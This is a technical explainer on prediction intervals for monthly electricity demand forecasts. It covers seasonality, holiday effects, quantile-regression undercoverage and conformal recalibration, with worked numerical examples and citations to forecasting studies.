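Seasonal swings often grow as the series grows. The classic example is the monthly number of passengers on international flights by American airlines from 1949 to 1960. *Probabilistic Seasonality* (Saad and Walker, 2026) fits a trend and one pair of harmonics multiplied by time to these data, then simulates new series from the fit. In the seventh year of the simulated series, the summer peak is about 50,000 passengers above the trend. A fixed pair fitted to the first six years would put it only 24,000 above. By the same calculation as for air conditioning, a 90% interval based on the fixed pair would cover about 77% of outcomes that July.

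The usual remedy is to take logarithms. If demand is a level multiplied by a seasonal factor, then

$$\ln(\text{level}\times\text{factor}) = \ln(\text{level}) + \ln(\text{factor}),$$

so fixed harmonics are suitable again, and the fitted quantiles convert directly back to GWh. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) models electricity load this way.

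Taking logarithms works only if the seasonal swings are a constant percentage of the level. In Saad and Walker's simulations, the swings grow from about 1% of the trend to 20%, so logarithms would not make them constant. The noise in those simulations is constant when measured in passengers, so logarithms would also make it shrink over time. A square root is a milder transformation, and OTexts' *Complex seasonality* uses it to keep the limits of its intervals positive.

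Even if seasonal swings are proportional to the level, the errors may not be. The model in *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) multiplies a level by a seasonal shape and a random percentage error. Its 90% intervals covered 91.1% of outcomes for monthly tourism but only 78.2% for road traffic. The paper attributes the low traffic coverage to differences within the day that the model underestimates. For exchange rates, which have little seasonality, coverage was 99.6%.

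### Sharp peaks and dips

A few harmonics cannot follow an abrupt change. Suppose factory holidays reduce demand by 30 GWh every August and affect no other month. A least-squares fit with $K$ pairs of harmonics, for $K$ up to 5, reproduces only $(1+2K)/12$ of this one-month dip. In Italy the summer break is long enough that *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* (2021) treats 5 to 24 August as special days.

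One harmonic pair therefore lowers the August forecast by only 7.5 GWh. It also lowers the July and September forecasts by 6.8 GWh each, although the drop in demand occurs only in August. August demand is still 22.5 GWh below the forecast on average, so an interval of the correct width, ±9.9 GWh, would miss about 98% of Augusts. Five pairs leave an error of 2.5 GWh that alternates in sign from month to month. An August dummy removes the error with one coefficient, but only six observations determine that coefficient.

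In daily data the dips are narrower. *Assessing the Shortfall Risk of GB Electricity Grid* (2026) describes about two weeks of low demand around Christmas, in the middle of Britain's peak season. Three yearly sine-cosine pairs reproduce only 27% of the depth of a 14-day dip at its centre. Ten pairs reproduce 74%, but they also create ripples that make the fitted curve too high, by 13% of the dip's depth, about three and a half weeks either side of its centre. Reaching the full depth takes about 16 pairs, or 32 coefficients, and the ripples remain.

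More flexible models can also forecast Christmas poorly. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) tested a neural network on a group of households. Its daily error was around 10% on most days from October to mid-December but peaked over Christmas, reaching 36.6% on one day.

A separate holiday term also keeps the holiday dip from distorting the harmonics' fit to the rest of the year. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), which describes Google's forecasting system, recommends estimating holiday effects before seasonal ones for this reason. The forecaster still has to decide when the holiday begins and ends. For the Christmas period, Zimmermann and Ziel use 18 December to 6 January, while the Italian study starts on 22 December.

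The effects of some holidays build up and then fade. According to *Mid-Long Term Daily Electricity Consumption Forecasting Based on Piecewise Linear Regression* (2023), the Chinese Spring Festival affects electricity use for about 21 days, most strongly in the middle. A single dummy would give all 21 days the same effect, and a separate dummy for each day would need 21 coefficients. The study instead uses a cubic function of the distance from the festival's fourth day, which needs three.

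### Holidays that move

A fixed seasonal pattern captures only the average effect of a moving holiday on each month. Suppose Easter lowers demand by 12 GWh in the month it falls in, which was April in five of the six years and March in the other. Month dummies fitted by least squares would take 10 GWh off every April and 2 GWh off every March. If Easter then falls in March, the forecast is 10 GWh too high for March and 10 GWh too low for April. An interval of ±9.9 GWh around the forecast would contain demand in each of those months only about half the time.

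Ramadan moves much further, because the Islamic year has only 354 or 355 days and the fast begins about 11 days earlier each year. If it begins on 15 April in the first year of the data, it begins around 20 February in the sixth year and 29 January in the eighth. No February in the data has more than about nine days of fasting, but the February of the eighth year has 27. A regressor equal to the share of each month's days that fall in Ramadan can predict the effect, which a February dummy can't, because the model can estimate the effect from March and April and apply it to February.

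With daily data, a 0 or 1 regressor is enough. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) uses one for food consumption in four mainly Muslim countries, where the dips during Ramadan are among the most noticeable features of the series. *Human Sexual Cycles are Driven by Culture and Match Collective Moods* (2017) instead rearranged the calendar for weekly data, centring each year on Eid al-Fitr, the festival that ends the fast, and shortening the year to 50 weeks.

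Holidays with a fixed date pose a different problem in daily data because they fall on different weekdays from year to year. Zimmermann and Ziel found that Good Friday and Easter Monday had a consistent effect on German load, while the effect of 1 May depended on the weekday. The reduction was negligible in 2016, when 1 May was a Sunday. Estimating a separate effect for each weekday would leave even fewer observations per effect in six years of data. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) describes this problem in France, where Assumption Day fell on a Saturday in 2009. The data used for fitting contained no example of that holiday at a weekend, so the study used the previous year's weekday pattern.

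A holiday that occurs once a year provides far too little data to estimate separate coefficients for the 5% and 95% quantiles. The forecaster can give the holiday the same effect at every quantile level, and can also shrink the estimate towards zero, as the popular forecasting program Prophet does. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) explains that Prophet gives holiday effects a normal prior centred on zero.

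For example, suppose that distribution has a standard deviation of 10 GWh and the noise has one of 20 GWh. If demand was 30 GWh below normal on the only holiday in the data, the estimated effect is −6 GWh. If six holidays averaged 30 GWh below normal, the estimate is −18 GWh. This shrinkage keeps the model from treating a chance event as a permanent holiday effect, but it also underestimates effects that really are large.

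If there are too few events even for that, the forecaster can widen the interval. *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue* (2021) had only two years of grocery sales, which was not enough for holiday-week dummies, so it suggests treating those weeks as missing data and setting a very high uncertainty on their effects in advance.

### How many Januaries does a month need?

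If the model has only month dummies, the same shortage affects every month. With six Januaries, as before, the nominal 90% interval runs from the smallest value to the largest and covers the next January's value with probability 5/7, or 71%. Over the 24-month forecast, the utility should expect about seven misses instead of two or three.

With $n$ Januaries, the range from the smallest to the largest covers the next one with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. This reaches 90% at $n = 19$, but more data do not always help:

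| Januaries | Ranks of the fitted 5% and 95% quantiles | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1st and 6th | 71% |
| 12 | 1st and 12th | 85% |
| 19 | 1st and 19th | 90% |
| 21 | 2nd and 20th | 82% |
| 39 | 2nd and 38th | 90% |

With 21 Januaries, 5% of the sample is slightly more than one observation, so the fitted limits move inwards to the second-smallest and second-largest values.

These figures are averages over many possible samples. With six Januaries, there is an 11% chance that the interval's true coverage is below 50%, and the same chance that it is 90% or more. And over 19 years, the seasonal pattern may well change.

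Adjusting the interval afterwards also takes data. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, study a method that moves both limits by the same amount, chosen from errors on observations not used for fitting. It needs at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ such observations, where α is the allowed share of misses. A 90% interval for January therefore needs at least nine Januaries beyond those used for fitting, and adjusting a single 95% limit would need 19.

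Harmonics avoid the shortage by sharing information between neighbouring months, but the forecaster has to assume that the limits change smoothly over the year. With the winter dummy, the forecaster assumes instead that November to February all have the same spread.

### When the misses gather in one season

The constant-width interval for the demand series has the right coverage over the year but not in winter. Coverage can be even worse in a single month. An interval that missed every January value and no others would still cover 92% of the year.

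Fernández-Zapico and colleagues' 90% intervals for day-ahead solar output covered 91% of outcomes overall, but 95% in spring, 94% in summer, 88% in winter and 87% in autumn. This is probably because the intervals extend the same distance from the forecast in every season, although the errors were larger in autumn and winter. With 70 days per season, the shortfalls in winter and autumn could also be due to chance.

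Fernández-Zapico and colleagues found even larger differences between seasons for electricity prices, with coverage falling from 83% in winter to 69% in spring, 66% in summer and 22% in autumn. They attribute the decline to rising gas prices during 2021, so an autumn dummy would have been the wrong remedy. It takes several years of forecasts to tell a seasonal effect from a temporary drop in coverage. The weather study had three test years, and coverage generally varied more between seasons than between years.

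Adjusting each season's intervals separately helps when the difference is seasonal. In the weather study, this reduced the largest seasonal deviation at ten days from 2.1 to 1.3 percentage points and improved the interval score at every forecast length tested.

The same approach works for groups other than seasons. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) divided its five-minute forecasts into calm, active and volatile periods. With a single adjustment, the 90% intervals covered 93.9%, 89.5% and 87.3% of outcomes, respectively. Separate adjustments brought all three to about 88%, slightly below the target.

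*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) adjusted prediction intervals for renewable power according to conditions instead of fixed groups. A standard method widened the intervals by nearly the same amount at every hour. The paper's method widened them in the morning and evening and often narrowed them around midday, when the original intervals were already wide. Coverage was then close to the 80% target at all hours.

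These studies had thousands of forecasts to divide into groups, but the utility has only 24 winter months and needs most of them to fit the model.

### Removing the season first

Many forecasters estimate the trend and seasonal pattern first, subtract them, and model the quantiles of the remainder. They then add the trend and season back to both limits. This changes nothing if the second regression includes all the regressors from the first. Suppose the first step removes $x_t'\hat\gamma$. The loss in the second step is

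$$\rho_\tau\big((y_t-x_t'\hat\gamma)-x_t'b\big)=\rho_\tau\big(y_t-x_t'(b+\hat\gamma)\big),$$

so the second set of coefficients adjusts by exactly the amount removed, and the final limits are the same as in a single regression.

The method makes a difference only if the second step has fewer regressors. The utility could subtract the trend and 12 monthly averages, then fit the 5% and 95% quantiles of the remainder with only an intercept and a winter dummy. All 72 months would contribute to estimating the two quantiles, and the interval would still be wider in winter. Without the winter dummy, the interval would have the same width all year and, as Zhai and colleagues point out, could at best have the right coverage on average.

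The second step treats the estimated seasonal pattern as if it were known. OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition* acknowledges this for its forecasts of electrical equipment orders and justifies it on the grounds that the seasonal component is much less uncertain than the rest of the series.

On short records, subtracting monthly averages and then estimating quantiles of the remainder gives intervals that are too narrow. Suppose there are six years of data with no trend, and the noise has the same standard deviation σ all year. The average of six Januaries has a standard error of 0.41σ, so the error in forecasting the next January has a standard deviation of 1.08σ instead of σ. The remainders have a standard deviation of only 0.91σ, because each average was fitted to the same six values. Together, these effects reduce the coverage of a 90% interval to about 84%, even if the quantiles of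 the remainder are otherwise exact. Separate quantiles for each month would cover only 71%. Using one pair of harmonics instead of the 12 averages raises coverage to about 89%, provided the seasonal pattern is that smooth.

The calculation also assumes that the seasonal pattern is stable. Saad and Walker criticise the usual methods of seasonal adjustment for discarding the uncertainty about that pattern. In their simulations, X-13, the program that most statistical agencies use, gives no usable intervals for the seasonal component. After the COVID-19 recession disrupted American data, some of X-13's seasonal estimates kept changing for years. For both employment and housing starts, the revision to the estimate for the month of the shock was largest 37 months later.

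Saad and Walker's alternative averages over many possible models, so its intervals include uncertainty about whether a seasonal pattern exists and what form it takes. Its 95% intervals scored better than X-13's for seven of eight American economic series, although most of the differences could be due to chance. In simulations with 72 months of data, as many as the utility has, neither method's intervals were consistently better. All of the simulated series were seasonal, but the method detected seasonality in about 81% of them, and X-13 estimated the seasonal pattern more accurately at most horizons.

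## Why do the intervals cover less than they promise, and can recalibration fix it?

Even if the trend is straight, the seasonal pattern is stable and the model has exactly the right form, quantile regression tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The fitted curves follow some of the noise in the data as well as the lasting pattern, and new observations have different noise. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out the size of the effect. If an upper quantile at level τ has $d$ regressors besides the intercept and $n$ observations, its coverage is approximately

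$$\tau - \left(\tau - \tfrac12\right)\frac{d}{n} .$$

With ten observations per regressor, a 90% quantile covers about 86% of new outcomes. The shortfall grows as regressors are added and as τ moves away from the median, but it is roughly independent of the shape of the noise.

The intervals cover too little mainly because of errors in the estimated slopes. A slightly wrong slope makes the limit too low at some values of the regressors and too high at others. As with the fitted limits at month 96, this loses more coverage than it gains, because outcomes are denser just inside the limit than just outside it. An error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise, but Bai and colleagues showed that the slopes always have the larger effect in their setting.

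The proof of the formula assumes independent observations with normally distributed regressors, and that $n$ and $d$ grow together while $d/n$ stays small. In simulations with 100 regressors, the formula was accurate for small $d/n$. On real data about crime in American communities, with 100 regressors and 1,599 observations, a linear model of the 90% quantile covered 88.6% of new outcomes, and the formula predicted 87.5%. A large neural network fitted to the same data covered only 63%.

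### A rough guide for the utility

For a 90% interval, both limits are affected. The upper one loses about $0.45\,d/n$ of coverage and so does the lower one, which leaves $0.9 - 0.9\,d/n$. The theorem covers a single limit, though Bai and colleagues expect intervals to behave in the same way. For the utility's 72 months, this gives:

| Model | $d$ | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, one harmonic pair, winter dummy | 4 | 85% |
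| Trend, two harmonic pairs | 5 | 84% |
| Trend, five harmonic pairs | 11 | 76% |
| Trend, 11 month dummies | 12 | 75% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because dates are neither random nor normally distributed. With month dummies and no trend, for example, the formula gives 76%, while the exact figure is the 71% calculated earlier for six Januaries. The formula also applies to new observations whose regressors resemble those in the data. The utility is forecasting later months, where errors in the trend have a larger effect, so the coverage of its intervals is likely to be lower.

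### Correcting the quantile level

The simplest correction is to aim higher. Setting the formula equal to the desired coverage τ and solving for the level $a$ to use in the fit gives

$$a - \left(a-\tfrac12\right)\frac{d}{n} = \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{\tau - \frac{d}{2n}}{1-\frac{d}{n}} .$$

For τ = 0.9 and $d/n$ = 0.1, the level is 0.944. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) attributes a version of this adjustment to Bai and colleagues but gives the denominator as $1-\frac{d}{2n}$. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would lower the level to 0.895, below τ, and make the undercoverage worse.

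With two harmonic pairs, the utility would fit its upper curve at the 98.4% level instead of 95%, and its lower curve at 1.6%. Only about one of the 72 observations would then lie outside each curve. With more than seven regressors, the required level exceeds 100%, so this method can't fix the model with 11 month dummies.

Gibbs and colleagues first measured the problem in simulations with 300 observations, normal regressors and a target of 90%. Coverage was close to the target with one regressor and visibly low with 15 or 30. With 90 regressors, the quantile missed more than twice as often as it should have. (The formula gives a miss rate of 22% in that case.)

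They choose the level by leave-one-out cross-validation rather than by a formula. This removes one observation, refits the model to the rest, and checks whether the removed observation falls below the new curve. Repeating this for every observation gives an estimate of coverage on new data, and the forecaster picks the level that brings this estimate closest to the target. Their other main correction keeps the original level but chooses the intercept by the same cross-validation, refitting the slopes with the intercept held fixed.

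Both corrections fail if there are too many regressors. In the simulations, the level correction worked up to $d/n$ = 0.1, but at higher ratios even a level close to 100% left coverage too low. The intercept correction failed from about 0.3. Adding a ridge penalty, which shrinks the slopes by penalizing the sum of their squares, fixed both. Several combinations of penalty and correction can give the right overall coverage, so Gibbs and colleagues choose the one whose misses are least correlated with the regressors. For a model with a winter dummy, zero correlation would mean coverage is also right in winter.

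### All the leave-one-out results from one fit

Leave-one-out normally requires $n$ separate fits for each level tried. Gibbs and colleagues get all the results from a single fit, using numbers that linear programming software already computes.

Each observation acts like a force on the fitted curve. An observation above the curve pulls it up with force τ, and one below pulls it down with force $1-\tau$. These are the slopes of the pinball loss. At the minimum the forces balance, so the observations exactly on the curve supply whatever force is missing, each contributing between $-(1-\tau)$ and τ. In linear programming these forces are called dual variables.

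If an observation on the curve pulls upwards, removing it lets the curve drop below it. So an observation is below its own leave-one-out curve if its force is negative, and above it if its force is positive. For example, at τ = 0.7 the fitted quantile of 10, 12, 15, 19 and 30 is 19. The value above it pulls up with force 0.7, and the three below pull down with a total force of 0.9, so 19 must pull up with force 0.2. The 70% quantile of the other four values is 15, which is below 19. Three of the five forces are negative, so leave-one-out coverage is 60%, although four of the five values (80%) are at or below the original fit.

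This also explains where the undercoverage formula comes from. Suppose $N$ observations are below the curve and $p$ are on it, and the forces of those $p$ are spread evenly over their possible range, which is plausible if there are many observations per coefficient. Their average force is then $\tau-\frac12$, and the balance of forces is

$$N(1-\tau) = (n-N-p)\,\tau + p\left(\tau-\tfrac12\right),$$

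so $N = n\tau - p/2$. A share $1-\tau$ of the observations on the curve have negative forces. Adding these to $N$ gives the number below their leave-one-out curves:

$$n\tau - \frac p2 + p(1-\tau) = n\tau - p\left(\tau-\tfrac12\right).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the formula of Bai and colleagues, except that $p$ also counts the intercept.

On two real datasets, with 400 and 200 observations for fitting, ordinary quantile regression increasingly undercovered as Gibbs and colleagues added regressors. All their corrections kept the coverage of 90% intervals close to the target, and the level and intercept corrections gave the shortest intervals among the methods with accurate coverage. However, the observations were communities and news articles, which have no time order. In a demand series, leaving out month 40 tests a curve fitted to months on both sides of it, which measures the error from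 fitting noise but not the error from extending the trend to month 96.

*Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (Gibbs and Candès, 2025) proved a related result for regression with a ridge penalty. If $d/n$ stays fixed, intervals based on the size of the residuals in the fitting data undercover by an amount that does not vanish as the data grow. Full conformal inference removes this bias by including the new observation in the fit with a guessed outcome, and keeping only the guesses that do not produce an unusually large residual. This takes a lot of computation because the model has to be refitted for many guesses.

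### Conformalized quantile regression

A cheaper approach is to measure the errors of the fitted interval on data that played no part in the fit. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, split the data in two, fit the lower and upper quantiles to one part, and use the other part for calibration. Each calibration observation gets a score,

$$E_i = \max\{\hat q_{0.05}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat q_{0.95}(x_i)\}.$$

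The score is positive if the outcome is outside the interval, and equals its distance from the nearer limit. Inside the interval, the score is negative. Suppose the utility fits its curves to the first 48 months and calibrates on the other 24. Three of the scores might be:

| Calibration month | Fitted interval (GWh) | Demand (GWh) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 5 | 560 to 616 | 624 | 8 |
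| April, year 5 | 543 to 561 | 550 | −7 |
| July, year 5 | 507 to 523 | 502 | 5 |

With $m$ calibration scores and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the correction is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Here 25 × 0.9 is 22.5, so the correction is the 23rd smallest of the 24 scores, or the second largest. If the two largest scores are 11 and 8, the utility moves both limits outwards by 8 GWh in every month. A forecast of 583 to 641 for the next January becomes 575 to 649, and one of 531 to 547 for July becomes 523 to 555. If the original intervals had been too wide, the correction would have been negative and they would have shrunk.

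The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 25 when placed among the 24 calibration scores. The new outcome falls outside the corrected interval only if its score is one of the two largest, so coverage is 23/25, or 92%. In general, Romano and colleagues prove that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if there are no ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(m+1)$. This holds for any quantile regression method, however poor, and for any distribution of the data.

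The 92% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 24 scores, the utility's interval has about a 29% chance of true coverage below 90% and about an 11% chance of true coverage below 85%. The split also leaves 48 months of data instead of 72 for fitting the curves, which lowers the approximate coverage before correction from 84% to 81% for a model with two harmonic pairs.

Conformalized quantile regression is most useful when the spread of outcomes varies. In a simulated example from Romano and colleagues, its 90% intervals had an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for ordinary conformal prediction, which adds the same margin to a point forecast everywhere. Both methods covered about 91% of outcomes. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates the two limits separately to control the misses above and below. With 24 scores, this version would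 require the utility to move each limit by the largest error on its side.

The guarantee is also easy to lose in software. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen packages while developing a competing one. Two forecasting packages based their nominal 90% intervals on only two past errors by default, and covered 63% to 65% of simulated outcomes. No finite interval from two errors can guarantee coverage above two-thirds. Both packages also used the ordinary 90% quantile of the errors instead of the slightly higher rank that the proof requires, which gives about 87% coverage with 24 errors. Another package's variant of conformalized quantile regression made almost no correction and covered 58%, while the standard version covered 90% on the same data.

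### Why time series break the guarantee

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning that the observations would be just as likely in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Observations in a time series usually aren't, and *Probabilistic Load Forecasting with Deep Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Jensen, 2021) gives this as the reason standard conformal prediction does not suit electricity load.

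Suppose demand with no seasonal pattern grows steadily for 48 months, then grows 0.5 GWh a month more slowly. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh. A forecaster who has estimated the trend and noise perfectly from the first 48 months uses a 90% interval of ±20.6 GWh around the old trend line. Over the next 24 months, the line is up to 12 GWh too high, and the interval covers 85% of outcomes. Recalibrating on those 24 months widens the interval by about 3 GWh on each side, which would have raised coverage in that period to 90%. But from month 73 to month 96, the line is between 12.5 and 24 GWh too high. The recalibrated interval covers 66% of outcomes in those months and 49% in the last month. Without recalibration, the interval would cover 57% over the same 24 months.

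Part of the trouble is that the calibration errors come from forecasts 1 to 24 months beyond the fitting data, while the utility needs forecasts 25 to 48 months beyond it. The utility could make the horizons match by refitting the curves to all 72 months before forecasting, but the calibration errors would then come from the earlier curves, so the theorem would no longer apply exactly.

The original algorithm splits the data at random, which is worse for a series with a trend. Most calibration months then have fitting months on either side, so their scores again measure how well the model fills gaps. Manokhin tested a forecasting package that draws its calibration rows at random. Its 90% intervals for one hour ahead covered 86.8% of 2,184 test hours, though its calibration step also had other faults.

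Seasonality breaks exchangeability because winter and summer errors have different distributions. If the utility calibrated only on March to October, its correction would be far too small for January. Calibrating on whole years avoids this imbalance, but it still makes coverage right only on average over the year.

Dependence between neighbouring periods matters less, provided it fades quickly and the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the loss of coverage in this case and concludes that the loss is very mild. The proof needs enough calibration data for the dependence to average out, and with only 24 months, one unusual winter could determine the correction.

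### What a single constant cannot correct

Conformalized quantile regression moves the limits by the same amount everywhere, so it can correct average coverage but not a curve with the wrong shape. In the demand series, for example, the interval fitted with one harmonic pair and unlimited data covers too little in January and July and too much in October, but its coverage averages 90% over the year. The correction is therefore zero, and the monthly errors remain.

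The result is similar when the width of the intervals doesn't match how errors grow with the horizon. For the town whose demand follows a random walk, the errors of a fitted trend line have a standard deviation of about 16 GWh one month ahead and 35 GWh at 24 months. If the forecaster calibrates on errors from all 24 horizons together, the limits are about ±43 GWh at every horizon. Coverage is then 90% on average, but 99% one month ahead and about 79% at 24 months.

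Statnett applied the method to its boosted-tree intervals for cable flows, which already covered 80.2% of outcomes against a target of 80%. The correction added 2 megawatts to each limit, which raised coverage to 81.3% and left the interval score almost unchanged. Statnett still sees some value in the correction as protection against future miscoverage.

A separate correction for each season or horizon can use only the errors from that season or horizon, and the utility has only 13 test forecasts at the 24-month horizon. With so few errors, the rank rule selects the largest one. The forecasts also overlap, so the 13 errors carry less information than 13 independent errors would.

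### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of calibrating once, a forecaster can adjust the interval after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working rate $\alpha_t$, which they update by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. With a target miss rate of 10%, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises it to 0.1005, which narrows the next interval slightly. One miss cancels nine hits, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

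The proof takes only a few lines. If the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the rate goes back up. If it rises above one, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate comes back down. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. After $T$ periods,

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\left(T\alpha - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t\right),$$

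and since the left side is bounded, the average miss rate must be close to α:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T} .$$

The result requires no assumptions about the data, not even exchangeability. But it applies only to average coverage over a long run of forecasts, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal prediction. The intervals can still cover too little for long stretches if they cover too much at other times.

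The run also has to be very long. With γ = 0.005 and a target of 10%, the bound shrinks to one percentage point only after 18,100 periods, which is about two years of hourly data but 1,500 years of monthly data. A larger step of γ = 0.05 helps a little, but the bound for 24 months still allows any miss rate up to 89%. The larger step also makes the intervals unstable, because three misses in a row push the working rate below zero. With only 24 calibration scores and the exact rank rule, two misses are enough to make the interval infinite.

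Some packages keep the working rate between 0 and 1 to avoid infinite intervals, which are useless for planning capacity. Manokhin found two that do this and showed that the restriction removes the guarantee. On three drifting series, one package missed 14%, 20% and 33% of outcomes, while the theorem allows at most 10.6%. Without the restriction, the miss rate was 10.1%. On independent data the restriction made almost no difference, which is probably why ordinary tests had not revealed the fault.

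For long forecasts, feedback arrives too late to correct the intervals already issued. The utility needs intervals for all of the next 24 months now, and it will not know for two years whether the last one was right. It can use adaptive conformal inference to improve later forecasts, but today's interval for month 96 can reflect only errors already observed.

The method suits frequent short-term forecasts much better. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the daily volatility of stock prices and calculated coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. Coverage of Fannie Mae's volatility fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis with a fixed miss rate, but varied no more than expected by chance with the adaptive rate. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

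### Recent tests on time series

Stocker and colleagues compared several methods on simulated series of 900 observations, with 300 each for fitting, calibration and testing. When the series was stationary, ordinary split conformal prediction covered close to 90% of outcomes, and the adaptive methods offered no clear benefit. When the mean jumped at the start of the test period by one standard deviation of the noise, split conformal prediction covered only about 84%. Adaptive conformal inference stayed near 90%, as did a method that keeps replacing old errors with new ones. The test was deliberately hard on fixed calibration because the forecasting model was never refitted after the jump. The review also reports success for two schemes that give recent calibration errors more weight, which is puzzling because, as the review describes them, they use only errors from before the jump.

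The test closest to the utility's problem is a benchmark in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026). It covers more than 3,000 monthly sales series, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead and a target coverage of 90%. The forecasts came from ARIMA models, which use past values and past errors, rather than from quantile regression. Split conformal prediction with a separate correction for each horizon had the best interval score, followed by ordinary intervals based on the normal distribution and then adaptive conformal inference. All three reached the target coverage. The differences among them were too small to detect until Sabashvili added more series.

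Three other methods gave intervals that covered fewer outcomes than promised. One was a package's built-in conformal option, which Manokhin had found to use only two past errors by default. Sabashvili kept the default settings, so the low coverage may reflect that default more than any weakness of conformal prediction. The other two methods model or update the forecast errors on the assumption that the errors' behavior is fairly stable.

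Intervals with correct average coverage can still be poor. *RareCP* (2026) compares eight calibration methods on 22 forecasting datasets with a target of 80%. On hourly solar power, with one of the forecasting models, a single fixed correction covered 79% of outcomes and adaptive conformal inference covered 80%. Both had an interval score of 0.74, measured in standard deviations of the series. The paper's method, which calibrates on past errors from similar conditions, also covered 80% but had a better score of 0.48. Solar power suits this method because night and day differ so much. It could also draw on thousands of hours of data to find similar conditions, whereas the utility has only six past Januaries to compare with next January.

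## How do these models compare with other ways of making prediction intervals?

Recalibration corrects the size of an interval, but the trend and seasonal pattern still come from the underlying model. The main alternatives to that model differ in how they obtain these, and in whether their intervals widen with the forecast horizon.

### Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and resampled errors

Exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of the level, the slope and the effect of each calendar month, and revises them after every observation. In the simplest version with a trend, the slope $b$ and the monthly effects are fixed, and only the level changes:

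$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b + \kappa e_t .$$

Here $e_t$ is the error of the one-month-ahead forecast, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error that stays in the level for good. If the one-month errors have a standard deviation of σ, the error variance at horizon $h$ is

$$\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\kappa^2\right].$$

With κ = 0 the level follows a straight line and the interval never widens, as in a time-only quantile regression. The series becomes a random walk when κ = 1, and the variance then grows in proportion to $h$. The software estimates κ, so the forecaster does not have to choose between these extremes. At κ = 0.3, for example, the 90% limits are ±1.6σ one month ahead and ±2.9σ at 24 months. Fuller versions also update the slope and the monthly effects, so the seasonal pattern can change over the years. ARIMA models do something similar by differencing the series and regressing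 it on its own past values and errors.

The usual intervals from both methods rely on normally distributed errors with a constant standard deviation, so they are as wide in July as in January. Some versions of exponential smoothing let the errors grow in proportion to the forecast. The utility's forecasts are about 613 GWh for next January and 539 GWh for next July, so these versions would make the January interval about 14% wider. The correct January interval is more than three times as wide as the correct July interval.

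Resampling past errors avoids assuming that they are normally distributed, but it still gives intervals of constant width. The trend and season still come from the point forecast, and the interval widens with the horizon only if the forecaster simulates whole paths. Statnett tested resampling on power cables, building 80% intervals by adding randomly drawn past errors to each forecast. Coverage was 74% with errors from the fitting data and 80% with errors from new data. Statnett also tried drawing from only the latest 20 errors so that the width could adapt, but coverage fell to 56% because conditions changed too fast for those errors to reflect them.

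### Boosted trees and neural networks

A decision tree splits the data by simple comparisons, such as whether the month number is above 60. Observations that end up in the same final group, called a leaf, get the same forecast. The forecast that minimizes the pinball loss for a leaf is the sample quantile of its outcomes.

In boosting, each new tree corrects the summed forecast of the earlier trees. Statnett explains that the software fits each new tree to the negative slope of the loss. For the pinball loss this slope has only two values, so the tree's target is τ for every outcome above the current forecast and −(1−τ) for every outcome below it. The tree groups observations that lie mostly on one side of the current forecast and moves the forecast for each group towards its observations. With enough data, trees can detect the jump in spread between October and November without a winter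 dummy.

However, they can't continue a trend. Every split on the month number lies within the 72 observed months. Month 96 is on the same side of all those splits as month 72, so its forecast includes no further trend. Adding more trees doesn't help, because a sum of functions that are all flat after month 72 is also flat.

Suppose the trees reproduce the demand series' seasonal pattern and spread exactly, and their last split on the month number is at month 60. Their forecasts then stay at the average level of the last 12 months. By July of the eighth year, the forecast is 24.5 GWh too low, and the 90% interval contains demand less than 1% of the time. In January of that year, coverage falls less, to about 76%, because the interval is wider.

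The usual remedy is to subtract a trend first, or to forecast the change from the same month a year earlier. The forecaster then has to decide how the trend continues, as with a straight-line model. Past values of the series are useful regressors for short horizons, but they do not solve the problem by themselves, because a tree treats all values above its highest split alike.

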